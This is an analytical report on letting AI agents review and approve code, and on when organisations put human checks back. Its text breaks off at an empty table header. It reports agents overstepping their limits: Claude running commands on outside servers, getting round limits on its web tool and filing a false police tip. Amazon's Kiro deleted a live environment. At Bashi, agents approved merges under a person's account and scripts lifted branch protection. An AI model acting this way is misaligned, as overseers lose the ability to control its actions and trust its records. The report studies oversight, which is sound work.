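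After Vercel began merging code without human review, its busiest time for merging moved from 2–4 pm to 6–10 pm, and the share of merges at weekends rose by 6.3 percentage points. Vercel presents this as a benefit because engineers no longer wait for a reviewer to come online. But at those hours, fewer colleagues may be available to notice a fault, and the author may be about to stop work. A team that relies on reverting faulty changes quickly could let the agent approve changes at any time but release them only when someone is watching.

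Reverting code can't undo some kinds of harm. Customer.io's reviewer caught a background job that would have sent whole user records, including names and email addresses, to an outside service that stores everything it receives. Reverting the job would have stopped further leaks but not recovered the records already sent. The same is true of a change that deletes data or emails the wrong customers. One of Rewind's review agents therefore checks whether a change can be reversed.

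A further problem for Claude Code is that it runs on users' own computers, so fixes reach them only through updates. According to paddo, the team always requires a person to approve changes to the automatic updater, billing, and the files that control its automated tests. Requiring prior approval for the updater is sensible because a faulty updater could stop its own fix from reaching users.

As a further safeguard, Rewind requires a person to merge any agent-written change that its model approves, and that person becomes responsible for shipping it. This preserves accountability without requiring anyone to read the code closely, but it may be little better at catching errors than the quick approvals that these systems were meant to replace.

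### What teams lose when colleagues stop reading code

Addy Osmani, who co-wrote the Claude Code team's account, observes in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that engineers used to learn how a system fits together as a side effect of reading each other's changes. Nobody had to plan this, because reading code was faster than writing it. A review without comments can therefore be useful, because the reviewer may have learned something from the change, though Vercel counts such reviews as having produced nothing. People still reviewed 43% of Vercel's low-risk changes when they didn't have to, and Phamous and colleagues say that some teams do so to share knowledge.

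Atomic Object's *Here’s What I’m Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review* was written less than a week after a team made a model's approval sufficient for merging, so it reports expectations rather than results. The developer who wrote it expected to learn less about unfamiliar parts of the system. The team also worried about missing requirements, because reviewers used to run the new code and check that it did what the customer had asked for. The team agreed to keep notifying everyone of every pull request, to require human review for changes to data models and interfaces because these are hard to reverse, and to let authors decide about other significant changes.

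Managers can also use code review to see how a team is getting on. In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (2026) recalls watching code review as a manager because team conflict was most likely to appear there. A model reviewer might spare people some of those arguments, but the manager would have to find another way to learn about the underlying disagreements.

Even the author may know less about the finished code. Osmani's *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (2026) explains that on the Claude Code team, an agent commonly handles problems that a reviewer finds, so the author may return to a pull request that has already changed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase. That is probably true of most large codebases, including those where people review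 everything. It matters more that at least one available person understands the part that has failed.

Engineers need that understanding to reverse a change quickly. An engineer on call has to recognise that something is wrong, work out which change caused it and judge whether undoing that change will break anything built on it. Agents can help with each of these steps, and a team could preserve some knowledge by having people read selected changes after they merge. But a lower revert rate would not show whether engineers were gradually losing their understanding of the code. A team could check by comparing how long engineers take to diagnose faults in code a colleague has read and in similar code only a model has reviewed.

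## Incidents that led organisations to restore human checks

Vercel, Intercom and Customer.io reported few bad outcomes from code that merged without human review. Anthropic and Amazon have had to explain incidents in which an AI agent reportedly did something nobody intended. Afterwards, Amazon added human approval, while Anthropic mainly cut its agents off from the internet.

### What Claude did on real websites

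Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes unintended actions by Claude on other organisations' websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task as given.

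The cases that Anthropic describes in detail came from ordinary work such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the report. If Claude runs a calculation on a server it has no right to use, a review of the finished work could easily miss the problem because the answer may still be correct. A fresh-context reviewer therefore needs the record of what the agent did as well as the answer.

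Letting an agent continue after a reviewer blocks it is also risky, because the agent may keep trying. Claude Code's auto mode pauses only after three blocks in a row. If a reviewer misses 10% of harmful attempts, independently each time, an agent that makes up to three attempts would get one through 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of the time.

### How Anthropic found the cases

Most of the known cases happened during evaluations. Anthropic runs each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, partly to catch rare behaviour, so 100 tasks could produce 100,000 runs, too many for people to approve every action.

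No reviewer stopped these actions, so any model checking them at the time missed them. Anthropic found most of the cases by going back through transcripts of Claude's runs. It began in July with cybersecurity evaluations that should have had no internet access, then reviewed evaluations that were meant to have it. The operator of an outside service that Claude had used also reported one of the behaviours.

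In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a classifier that monitors an agent as it runs. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person, so the agent can't try again. But the classifier looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access, so it might not flag an agent that submits a form on a website it was allowed to visit.

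### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Its task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026).

The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, a date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from* (2026). That was 81 days after Claude submitted the tip, including the time Anthropic took to find it and report it. The police, who had never received the tip, then found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

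The harm was therefore small, but Anthropic's own checks did nothing to limit it. If the tip had reached a detective, the police could have spent weeks on it before anyone told them it was false. A long delay also lets an agent repeat an error. An agent that submitted one false form a week would submit about 12 in 81 days, while a person who noticed the first could prevent the rest.

A reviewer that compared the action with the instructions might have allowed it, because the instructions told Claude to perform tasks on whatever pages came up. The person who wrote them probably didn't anticipate a police tip line. Anthropic thinks some of the failures might not have happened if the tasks had clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the limits on network use. It also notes that users give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so better wording in evaluations can't be the only safeguard.

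### Why Anthropic suspended live internet access

Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its security and monitoring measures work. It did so even though it judged the real-world impact of the known cases to be minimal. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that its alignment training isn't yet sufficient for skills such as web search and computer use. If training can't reliably prevent the behaviour and Anthropic may not discover it for weeks, removing access is the safer choice.

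The suspension has drawbacks. Developers normally run public web-search benchmarks on the live internet, so Anthropic will find it harder to compare Claude with other models. Anthropic also loses a setting in which it discovered this behaviour. The suspension covers only evaluations, but some cases occurred when employees were using Claude for their own work.

### Amazon's December outage

In mid-December 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. Amazon confirmed the outage to Reuters on 20 February 2026, after the Financial Times had linked it to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Amazon also published a reply to the newspaper, and the two disagree about much of the rest.

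| | Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter and employees | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment the service ran in | User error: a misconfigured role gave an engineer broader permissions than expected |
| Extent | A 13-hour interruption to a system used by customers | One service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
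| Part played by AI | AI tools had the same permissions as the engineer using them | A coincidence, because any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem |
| Second incident | One involving Amazon Q Developer, another AI coding tool | No second event affected AWS |

The two explanations of the cause are compatible. Kiro could delete the environment only because it had permission, but an engineer with the same permission might never have chosen to delete it. Amazon didn't deny in its reply that Kiro made that choice. According to The Decoder, Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That statement would be more reassuring if it came with a comparison of how often changes fail with and without those tools.

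The second incident is harder to assess. Amazon first told the Financial Times that the incident hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service", then called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if something went wrong internally without disrupting AWS.

According to the Financial Times story *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, the engineers in both cases didn't need a second person's approval, although such changes normally require it. Amazon said that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. It's unclear whether the engineer in December saw and approved the deletion itself or had only given Kiro general permission to make changes.

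### The approval rules that followed

Amazon says its new safeguards include "mandatory peer review for production access". This could mean that a colleague must approve each change to a live system, or only that a colleague must approve an engineer's access to it. Only approval of each change would have required a second person to review the deletion. Approval of access might have revealed the misconfigured role, but once the engineer had access, Kiro could have used it without further approval.

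After a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site in early 2026, the company's retail business reportedly required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off for any AI-assisted change. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* describes a briefing note that set out this rule. Amazon called its review of the site's availability "part of normal business", so the report is stronger evidence of concern about approvals than of what caused the outages.

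The reported rule requires approval based on who made a change and whether AI helped, not on how much damage the change could do. A junior engineer would need approval for an AI-assisted correction to a help page, but a senior engineer's agent could change a payment system without it. As engineers use AI for more of their work, the rule would also cover almost everything junior staff produce. Senior engineers could then develop approval fatigue, which Meta and Vercel limit by reserving human review for changes that look risky.

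### What would have stopped each incident

The judgments in the table are necessarily rough, because the public accounts omit many details.

| Incident | Did a model review the action first? | Would a person probably have caught it? | Would narrower permissions have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip | Not known | Yes, if shown the completed form | Yes, if Claude couldn't submit forms on live websites |
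| Commands run on outside servers | Not known | Only with some security knowledge | Yes, if Claude couldn't reach those servers |
| Data behind a token or fee | Not known | Probably, if told that access was restricted | Yes, if Claude couldn't reach the site |
| Cost Explorer outage | Not known | Probably, if the plan clearly said it would delete a live environment | Yes, if Kiro couldn't delete that environment |
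| Amazon shopping site outages | Not known | Too little detail to judge | Too little detail to judge |

These cases show what an agent can do when no effective check comes before its actions. They aren't evidence that self-review fails or that a person does better, because self-review isn't known to have run in any of them. An approval classifier, for example, might have stopped the deletion.

Human reviewers are also easy to overestimate. A false murder tip looks like an obvious mistake on its own, but a reviewer might have missed it after approving 200 harmless forms. The testers in Anthropic's August study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A reviewer might have been more likely to notice the Kiro deletion, because a plan to delete and recreate an environment is easier to understand than a single command.

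Narrower permissions look like the most dependable remedy in these cases, since they work even when every reviewer is wrong, provided the agent can't get around them. Claude evaded limits on its own web tool, so limiting one tool isn't enough if the agent can reach the same result another way. Permissions can also be wider than anyone realises. Amazon traced its outage to a misconfigured role, and in the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed over the summer, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access but was connected by mistake. A team can test for this before an agent starts work, for example by checking that the agent's account can't delete a dummy database.

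Permissions can't settle every case. An agent that has to submit genuine forms needs permission to submit forms, so someone or something still has to tell genuine forms from false ones. If an agent has permission to delete a live environment, reverting its code afterwards may not restore the service quickly.

### Why incidents can't give a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of chances to fail. Public incident reports rarely give a reliable figure for either.

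The number of known failures depends on how thoroughly someone searches for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. That search left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found this set in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and it contained a fourth case from January.

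Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This self-review after the event found the four known cases and no others as serious. Finding all four is encouraging, but a search that missed half of all such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time. The true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 53%, even if Anthropic hadn't designed the search with those four cases in mind.

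The number of chances to fail is just as uncertain. Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in about 120 million. The second rate is roughly 2,500 times lower, even though Claude's behaviour hadn't changed. The larger search included many transcripts in which Claude had no opportunity to reach an outside system. For Amazon, a useful rate would require the number of comparable changes Kiro made to live systems, and comparing Kiro with people would require the same figures for changes made by hand.

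Published incident counts also make comparisons between companies unreliable. Suppose one company has 100 incidents, finds 50 and publishes them all, while another has 200, finds 20 and publishes them all. The second company looks safer even though it had twice as many incidents. Companies also have little reason to publish the much larger number of cases in which a reviewer stopped an agent in time, and without those nobody can calculate the reviewer's miss rate.

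Delays in discovering incidents make short records look better than they should. If every incident took 81 days to discover, a three-month trial would reveal only those from about its first ten days. Customers usually notice an outage much sooner, but an improper data disclosure or a false form can go unnoticed for far longer. A company that reports three months without an incident should therefore also report how it searched for incidents and how long it waited after the last change before counting them.

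## Bashi AI's audit of approvals recorded under a person's name

After its outages, Amazon said it would require peer review for access to live systems. A company can use its repository's records to check whether such a rule was followed, but only if each account is used solely by its owner. At Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software, agents were also using people's accounts. Manji, its technical lead, examined all 786 pull requests that the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. He matched GitHub's records to saved transcripts of the agent sessions that did much of the work.

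The software reads borrowers' confidential financial documents, and prospective clients wanted to know how Bashi protects those documents, so the company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an independent accountant examines an organisation's controls over its systems. The engineering team was Manji and two software engineers, all using Claude Code. Agents were involved in at least 229 of the pull requests and probably in 657.

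None of the agents had its own GitHub account. Manji's sessions used his login, which could open, approve and merge pull requests and also change the rules that protected the code. One session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another ran the merges.

The study covers only one company. Manji, who conducted it, also directed the agents, managed the two engineers and chose which incidents to record. He used Claude to help analyse the data and draft the paper. No auditor has assessed the evidence, and outsiders can't check the transcripts because they are confidential. But the main finding casts doubt on Manji's own approvals, so he had little reason to exaggerate it.

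### The rule and what SOC 2 asks for

Bashi's rule allowed a change into the main code only through a pull request that had passed a required test and had approval from someone other than its author. The same rule applied to releases. This is a form of separation of duties, which divides a task so that nobody can complete it alone. A bank might have one employee set up a large payment and another release it. A mistake or fraud then gets through only if the second person misses it or takes part.

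SOC 2 doesn't prescribe this rule. Auditors use criteria published by the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). In its *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), criterion CC8.1 calls for an organisation to authorise, test, approve and implement changes, among other steps, in a way that meets its objectives. A 2022 edition kept the criteria but revised the "points of focus", which help organisations and auditors apply them, according to Colby (2023) in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* lists separation of duties among the revisions, so that nobody can approve or test their own work. An organisation doesn't have to address every point of focus.

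CC8.1 doesn't require the approver to be a person. Bashi could have proposed a model's approval as its control and tried to persuade the auditor that this was enough. Instead, it offered approval by a second person as its evidence, so it matters whether a second person gave that approval.

### 263 merges that met the rule

Manji tested the rule without assuming that GitHub had enforced it. For each merge, he looked for a valid approval of the exact version merged, given by an account other than the author's. He also looked for a successful run of the required test on that version, completed before the merge. The table leaves out routine updates by a bot that keeps outside software libraries current.

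| Period | Merges | Met the rule |
|---|---|---|
| To 27 September, before the team worked under the rule | 391 | 103 |
| 28 September to 2 October, with some exceptions | 59 | 41 |
| From 3 October, all destinations | 273 | 267 |
| From 3 October, main code only | 263 | 263 |

By this measure, the control on the main code worked perfectly in the final two weeks. The next table divides those 263 merges by the account whose approval they rested on. The transcripts add that an agent submitted every one of the approvals from Manji's account:

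| Valid approval from | Pull request opened by | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's account | Manji's account | 185 |
| An engineer's account | The other engineer's account | 7 |
| Manji's account only, submitted by an agent | An engineer's account, marked as agent work | 57 |
| Manji's account only, submitted by an agent | An engineer's account, unmarked | 14 |

In the last two rows, 71 merges (27%) relied only on an approval that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. GitHub recorded each approval as an ordinary one by the technical lead. In 57 of these merges, an agent had also worked on the change. GitHub's record could therefore show two people agreeing when one Claude Code session had written the code and another had approved it, which was self-review if both sessions ran on the same model.

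Manji expects the auditor to test changes that reached production, and 43 of the 71 had reached it by 16 October. If an auditor sampled 25 of the 263 merges, about seven on average would depend on an approval submitted by an agent, but all 25 would pass. A larger sample wouldn't help, because GitHub doesn't record whether a person or an agent submitted the approval.

### Who made the decision

Any number of the 71 approvals, from none to all of them, could reflect a human decision. Manji sometimes decided to accept a change himself and had an agent submit the approval. At other times he left the judgment to a session he had told to look for faults. Both produced the same entry on GitHub, and he kept no record of which was which.

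Manji divides the history of a change into five steps to show where the evidence ends. The table covers changes that his account both approved and merged.

| Step | Evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the change | Agent markers, and commands in the transcripts | How much an agent wrote |
| Reviewing it | The agent's review in the transcripts, and the engineers' survey answers | What any person read |
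| Deciding to accept it | None | Whether Manji or a session decided |
| Submitting the approval | GitHub's record of the account, and the transcript of the session | Nothing |
| Merging | GitHub's record of the account, and the transcript of the session or script | On whose instruction |

The evidence is strongest for the step of submitting the approval. Between 28 September and 16 October, Manji's account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests. A session submitted every one of those approvals, most of them with a script that approved only if every check had passed. But there is no evidence about the decision to accept, which is the step that separation of duties depends on.

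The 192 merges with an engineer's approval aren't a clean comparison group either. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers. One engineer told him that review agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review, and that the engineer then checks the findings and decides what to post.

Public repositories can have the opposite problem, where a person's decision is recorded under a bot's name. Chung and Hassan found 54 pull requests that an automated account had merged. A person had already reviewed 33 of these, so the bot only carried out the last step. The other 21 had no recorded review, but a person may have set them to merge automatically once the tests passed. Counting merges by account would overstate the agents' authority in those repositories and could understate it at Bashi.

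### Agents that could switch the rule off

Sharing Manji's login also gave the agents control over the rule. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Over the next two days, during a recorded security emergency, scripts repeatedly lifted enforcement, each time for a single merge, and then restored it. During the transition, 17 merges into the main code or production broke the rule. Thirteen of them received approval afterwards and four never did.

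These exceptions show that the rule limited the agents only while the agents left it switched on. Manji describes the exceptions as deliberate, so they aren't evidence that the agents were evading control.

Written instructions were a weak substitute. In August, an agent told to research a question and take no action merged two pull requests, and the team found out from a routine query. Manji later counted 45 standing corrections the team had written for its agents. Only three were backed by a technical mechanism, and 35 were only text.

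The rule also covered only the main code and production. On 14 October, an agent merged seven pull requests from a chain of eight into working branches within 58 seconds. Each merge changed the next pull request in the chain, so the agent merged six of them with an approval of an older version, before the required test had started on the new one. An engineer then approved the combined change, and it passed the test before it entered the main code, so nothing broke the rule. Still, GitHub's history records all seven merges under Manji's name.

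### Approvals with conditions attached

A recorded approval can be misleading even when a person plainly made the decision. On 16 October, just after the study's cutoff, one of the engineers approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that the team first fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged both without the fix. The engineer later opened a separate pull request to add the fix for one of them.

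The engineer gave a conditional approval, but the pipeline treated it as unconditional. Manji concludes that reviewers should put conditions in a request for changes, which GitHub doesn't count as an approval. When agents do the merging, a reservation written in the text of an approval has no effect unless the agent happens to read it and act on it.

The number of approvals also overstates how much reviewing took place. GitHub cancels an approval when the code changes afterwards, and it did so 106 times between 28 September and 16 October. In 29 of those cases, the new commit merged the latest main code into the branch. The engineer described re-approving unchanged work after such an update as "close to zero effort".

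### When the engineers thought review helped

Manji asked both engineers whether they had read and understood every changed line in agent-built pull requests. On a five-point scale, one engineer answered three and the other four. They agreed more closely that review was useful when they tested a change against something outside the code.

One engineer ran the tests for an agent-built change five times and saw a test fail in three of the runs, although the automated run had passed. A test that fails 60% of the time will still pass a single run 40% of the time, but it will pass five runs in a row only about 1% of the time. The engineer got the problem fixed before the merge. The other engineer gave the example of boundary values, which are inputs at the edge of what the code should accept. Both said that review added little when it only repeated what a model or the automated tests had already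 done.

The two engineers were answering their manager's questions, so their answers are only illustrations. They fit the laboratory evidence that external feedback helps more than reviewing the same work again. But an agent can also run a test five times or try boundary values, so the engineers' answers support checking against outside facts more than they support having a person do it. A person may be most useful where someone has to know which facts to check, such as whether a figure taken from a borrower's accounts means what the software assumes.

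### Whether a signature on a model's findings is human review

The engineer leaves the line-by-line reading to review agents, but checks their findings against real data and decides whether to block the change. Whether this counts as human review depends on which purpose of sign-off it is meant to serve.

Human sign-off can catch far fewer errors than it appears to when the engineer checks only what the review agent reported. Suppose a set of changes contains 100 faults, and the agent reports 80 problems, of which 60 are real. An engineer who checks all 80 correctly will discard the 20 false alarms, but the 40 faults that the agent missed will remain. If the agent reports nothing, the sign-off catches no errors. The engineer can catch faults the agent missed only by looking for problems it didn't report, as with the test that failed in three of five runs.

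A person's signature can be enough to establish who authorized a change and who answers for it. Someone who understands what the change does, is free to refuse it and knowingly accepts it has made a real decision, even if they didn't read the code themselves. If an agent approved the change on its own judgment through Manji's account, no person would have made that decision, even though the approval would look the same on GitHub.

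So a signature on a model's findings is best described as a human decision based on a model's review. Calling it simply "human review" suggests that a person independently searched for faults, which may not have happened. Whether the signature would satisfy a law that requires human oversight is a separate question. Manji recommends that a team state what an approval means. At Bashi, according to that engineer, it means that a person validated the agents' findings and accepted the change, but did not necessarily read every line.

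### Separate identities and approvals that only people can give

Manji's main remedy is to give each agent role its own identity, so that GitHub's records distinguish its actions from a person's. This isn't enough alone, because on GitHub the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. He therefore also suggests a file that names only people as owners of the code, with a rule that an owner must approve each change. Agents could still comment and approve, but their approvals wouldn't satisfy the rule.

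Only people would be able to change the protection settings. An agent's own note that "the lead approved this" isn't independent evidence, so the person's decision has to arrive through a channel no agent can use, such as an account whose credentials only that person holds.

If Manji had personally approved the 71 merges over those two weeks, he would have handled about five a day, a modest amount of work for Bashi. A company that merges thousands of changes a day couldn't do the same without creating the approval fatigue that led others to automate the step. It could instead let a model approve some changes openly, as GitHub allows with Copilot. Copilot's approvals lapse when new commits arrive, just as a person's do. An auditor could then see which changes a model had approved and judge whether that was an adequate control.

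People might also review a change differently when they can see that an agent made it. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found that maintainers of public repositories merged pull requests from openly identified agents less often for nearly every type of change, but found no such pattern when the agent's involvement was undisclosed. Reviewers may look harder at work they know an agent produced, or the identified agents may have worked with less supervision. At Bashi, the engineer who uses review agents said that knowing who had prepared a change made no difference to the review.

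Separate identities would show who approved a change, but not how carefully they reviewed it. As Chung and Hassan point out, a 30-second approval and a thorough review look the same in GitHub's event records. Manji's checklist therefore includes occasionally asking reviewers what they read and what they rely on. Planting known faults would be a stronger test, since it doesn't depend on reviewers' accounts of how they work.

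Bashi hadn't tested most of these remedies when Manji finished the paper. Three days after the cutoff, its agents were still using his account. He planned to introduce separate identities before the auditor tested the controls, and to disclose the agent-submitted approvals in the system description, the document in which a company describes its systems to its auditor and customers.

The AICPA is consulting on changes to its standards for that document (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*) and to the criteria for the controls themselves. The proposed points of focus for controls include AI governance and the risks of automated decision-making (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). If approved, the new control criteria would apply to audits that start on or after 31 December 2027, although organisations could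 adopt them sooner. Until then, companies like Bashi will mostly have to work out with their auditors how much an agent's approval should count.

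## Legal duties to involve a person and Utah's prescription pilot

Some laws, including two in the EU, require a person to be involved, unlike the SOC 2 criteria. Where these laws apply, a model's review can't replace a person's, however few errors it misses. Utah, by contrast, has waived some of its rules so that an AI system can renew prescriptions. Physicians must approve renewals in advance at first, but the plan is to drop that prior approval once they have reviewed enough cases.

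### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. Some are used for purposes the Act lists, including hiring, exam grading, credit scoring of individuals and the safety of critical infrastructure. Others are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, that need an outside assessment before sale. An agent that fixes a shop's payment page normally falls in neither group, so the Act doesn't require a person to approve its pull request.

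The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The overseers don't generally have to approve every output in advance, and where the risk is low, it may be enough for someone to monitor the system and be able to stop it. But the overseers must be people, so a second model can help them but not replace them.

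The Act also requires the developer to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This requirement is modest, since awareness may not change behaviour and the Act doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. But an on-screen warning seems unlikely to be enough, because the oversight as a whole must be effective.

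Article 14 specifies how many people must approve a result only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement would be disproportionate. The rule allows both people to see the system's suggested match before they look for themselves, so they could easily make the same mistake.

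These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Because the original dates may have changed, a company should check the current consolidated text of the Act.

### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA judgment

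Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan is a typical example. The right applies whatever technology produced the decision.

The GDPR allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents, with stricter conditions for health data. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. The GDPR can therefore allow a human to step in after the decision rather than sign off before it.

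In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about the score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court was also worried that SCHUFA's argument would leave a gap in protection, because the lender wouldn't know how the score had been calculated and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

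### Whether a routine click is enough

Under the GDPR, routinely clicking "approve" probably doesn't count as human involvement. The most direct authority is guidance that EU data protection regulators adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, though it doesn't bind courts. Under that guidance, token involvement isn't enough. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The SCHUFA ruling supports the same conclusion less directly, because it concerned a score passed to another company, not an employee approving decisions.

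A company could show real human involvement with cases where reviewers overruled the model, and with evidence that they had enough time and information to do so. Adding a second model wouldn't help, because a decision made by two models in sequence is still solely automated.

Courts have had little chance to interpret Article 14 of the AI Act, so the authority is the text itself. A click by someone who can't understand the output, or can't realistically reject it, is hard to describe as effective oversight. For a biometric match, a click should be enough if it records a real comparison, but without one the person has only confirmed the match, not verified it. Under the Act's recitals, the system's logs can record the comparison.

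### What Utah allows Doctronic to do

Utah runs a programme that temporarily waives rules so companies can test AI. The terms for Doctronic, a health technology company, appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. Utah announced the Doctronic pilot in January 2026. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

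The agreement lists 192 drugs, ranging from vitamins and melatonin to antidepressants, birth control, blood thinners and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. Utah has since removed one drug. The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new one, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. Doctronic then checks a prescription database for newer prescriptions. The AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms and recent lab tests, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the request to a physician. It must refer a request if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, conflicting information, signs of complications or a case outside its guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

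Apart from those requests, the system itself decides when to involve a person. Doctronic also proposed having a language model review every patient interaction. The agreement doesn't specify whether the model that handles the renewals would also do this review, which would make it self-review.

### How physicians' approval ends

The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

| Phase | Renewals | Physician review |
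|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later ones | 5–10% each month, afterwards |

Other accounts differ. Medical Economics (2026) reports that physicians must review 250 renewals in each drug class. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, so that would mean 2,250 reviews before the AI could act alone in all of them. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, far less than the agreement requires.

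The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum results. Read literally, it could let the requirement for physicians' prior approval end after 250 patients, whatever the results. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) is stricter, stating that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before phase two begins. About seven months after the announcement, the pilot was still in phase one.

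### What 250 reviewed cases can show

By the 3/n rule, even if physicians found nothing wrong in 250 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. The next table shows how likely a dangerous type of error is to appear at least once during the reviews, assuming cases are independent and physicians recognise every error.

| How often the error occurs | Chance of at least one in 250 cases | Chance of at least one in 1,250 cases |
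|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 renewals | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 71% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 12% |

Phase one is therefore long enough to reveal a common fault, but it would probably miss a fault that harms one patient in a thousand. Phase two is more informative, but by then the patient may already have the medicine.

The cases also have to cover a long list of drugs. If patients requested all 192 equally often, about 52 would not appear in the first 250 cases. Real demand is uneven, so more would probably be missing. A good record with blood pressure tablets is little evidence about flecainide, where a mistake could be much more serious. A threshold for each drug class would help, but even drugs in the same class can carry very different risks.

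Any change to the system weakens the evidence further. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the AI to approve more requests, because it had referred some unnecessarily. The 250 reviews would then cover a more cautious version than the one treating patients. Even so, Utah's second pilot, with a company called Legion, also starts with physician review of 250 requests, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

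### Results since January

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. For the other 9%, that physician asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two supported renewal in 97% of cases.

The 97% figure is generous because a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first disagreed with the AI, which could raise the AI's score but never lower it. Nobody rechecked the other 91% for errors the first physician had missed. Both physicians also relied on information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about something important, they might both approve the renewal.

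Agreement with approvals also isn't the miss rate. Of the 28% of cases that the AI referred, physicians thought 69% of the referrals were right and the rest overly cautious. If those shares apply to all referrals, 1,000 requests would look like this:

| | Renewal appropriate | Physician needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
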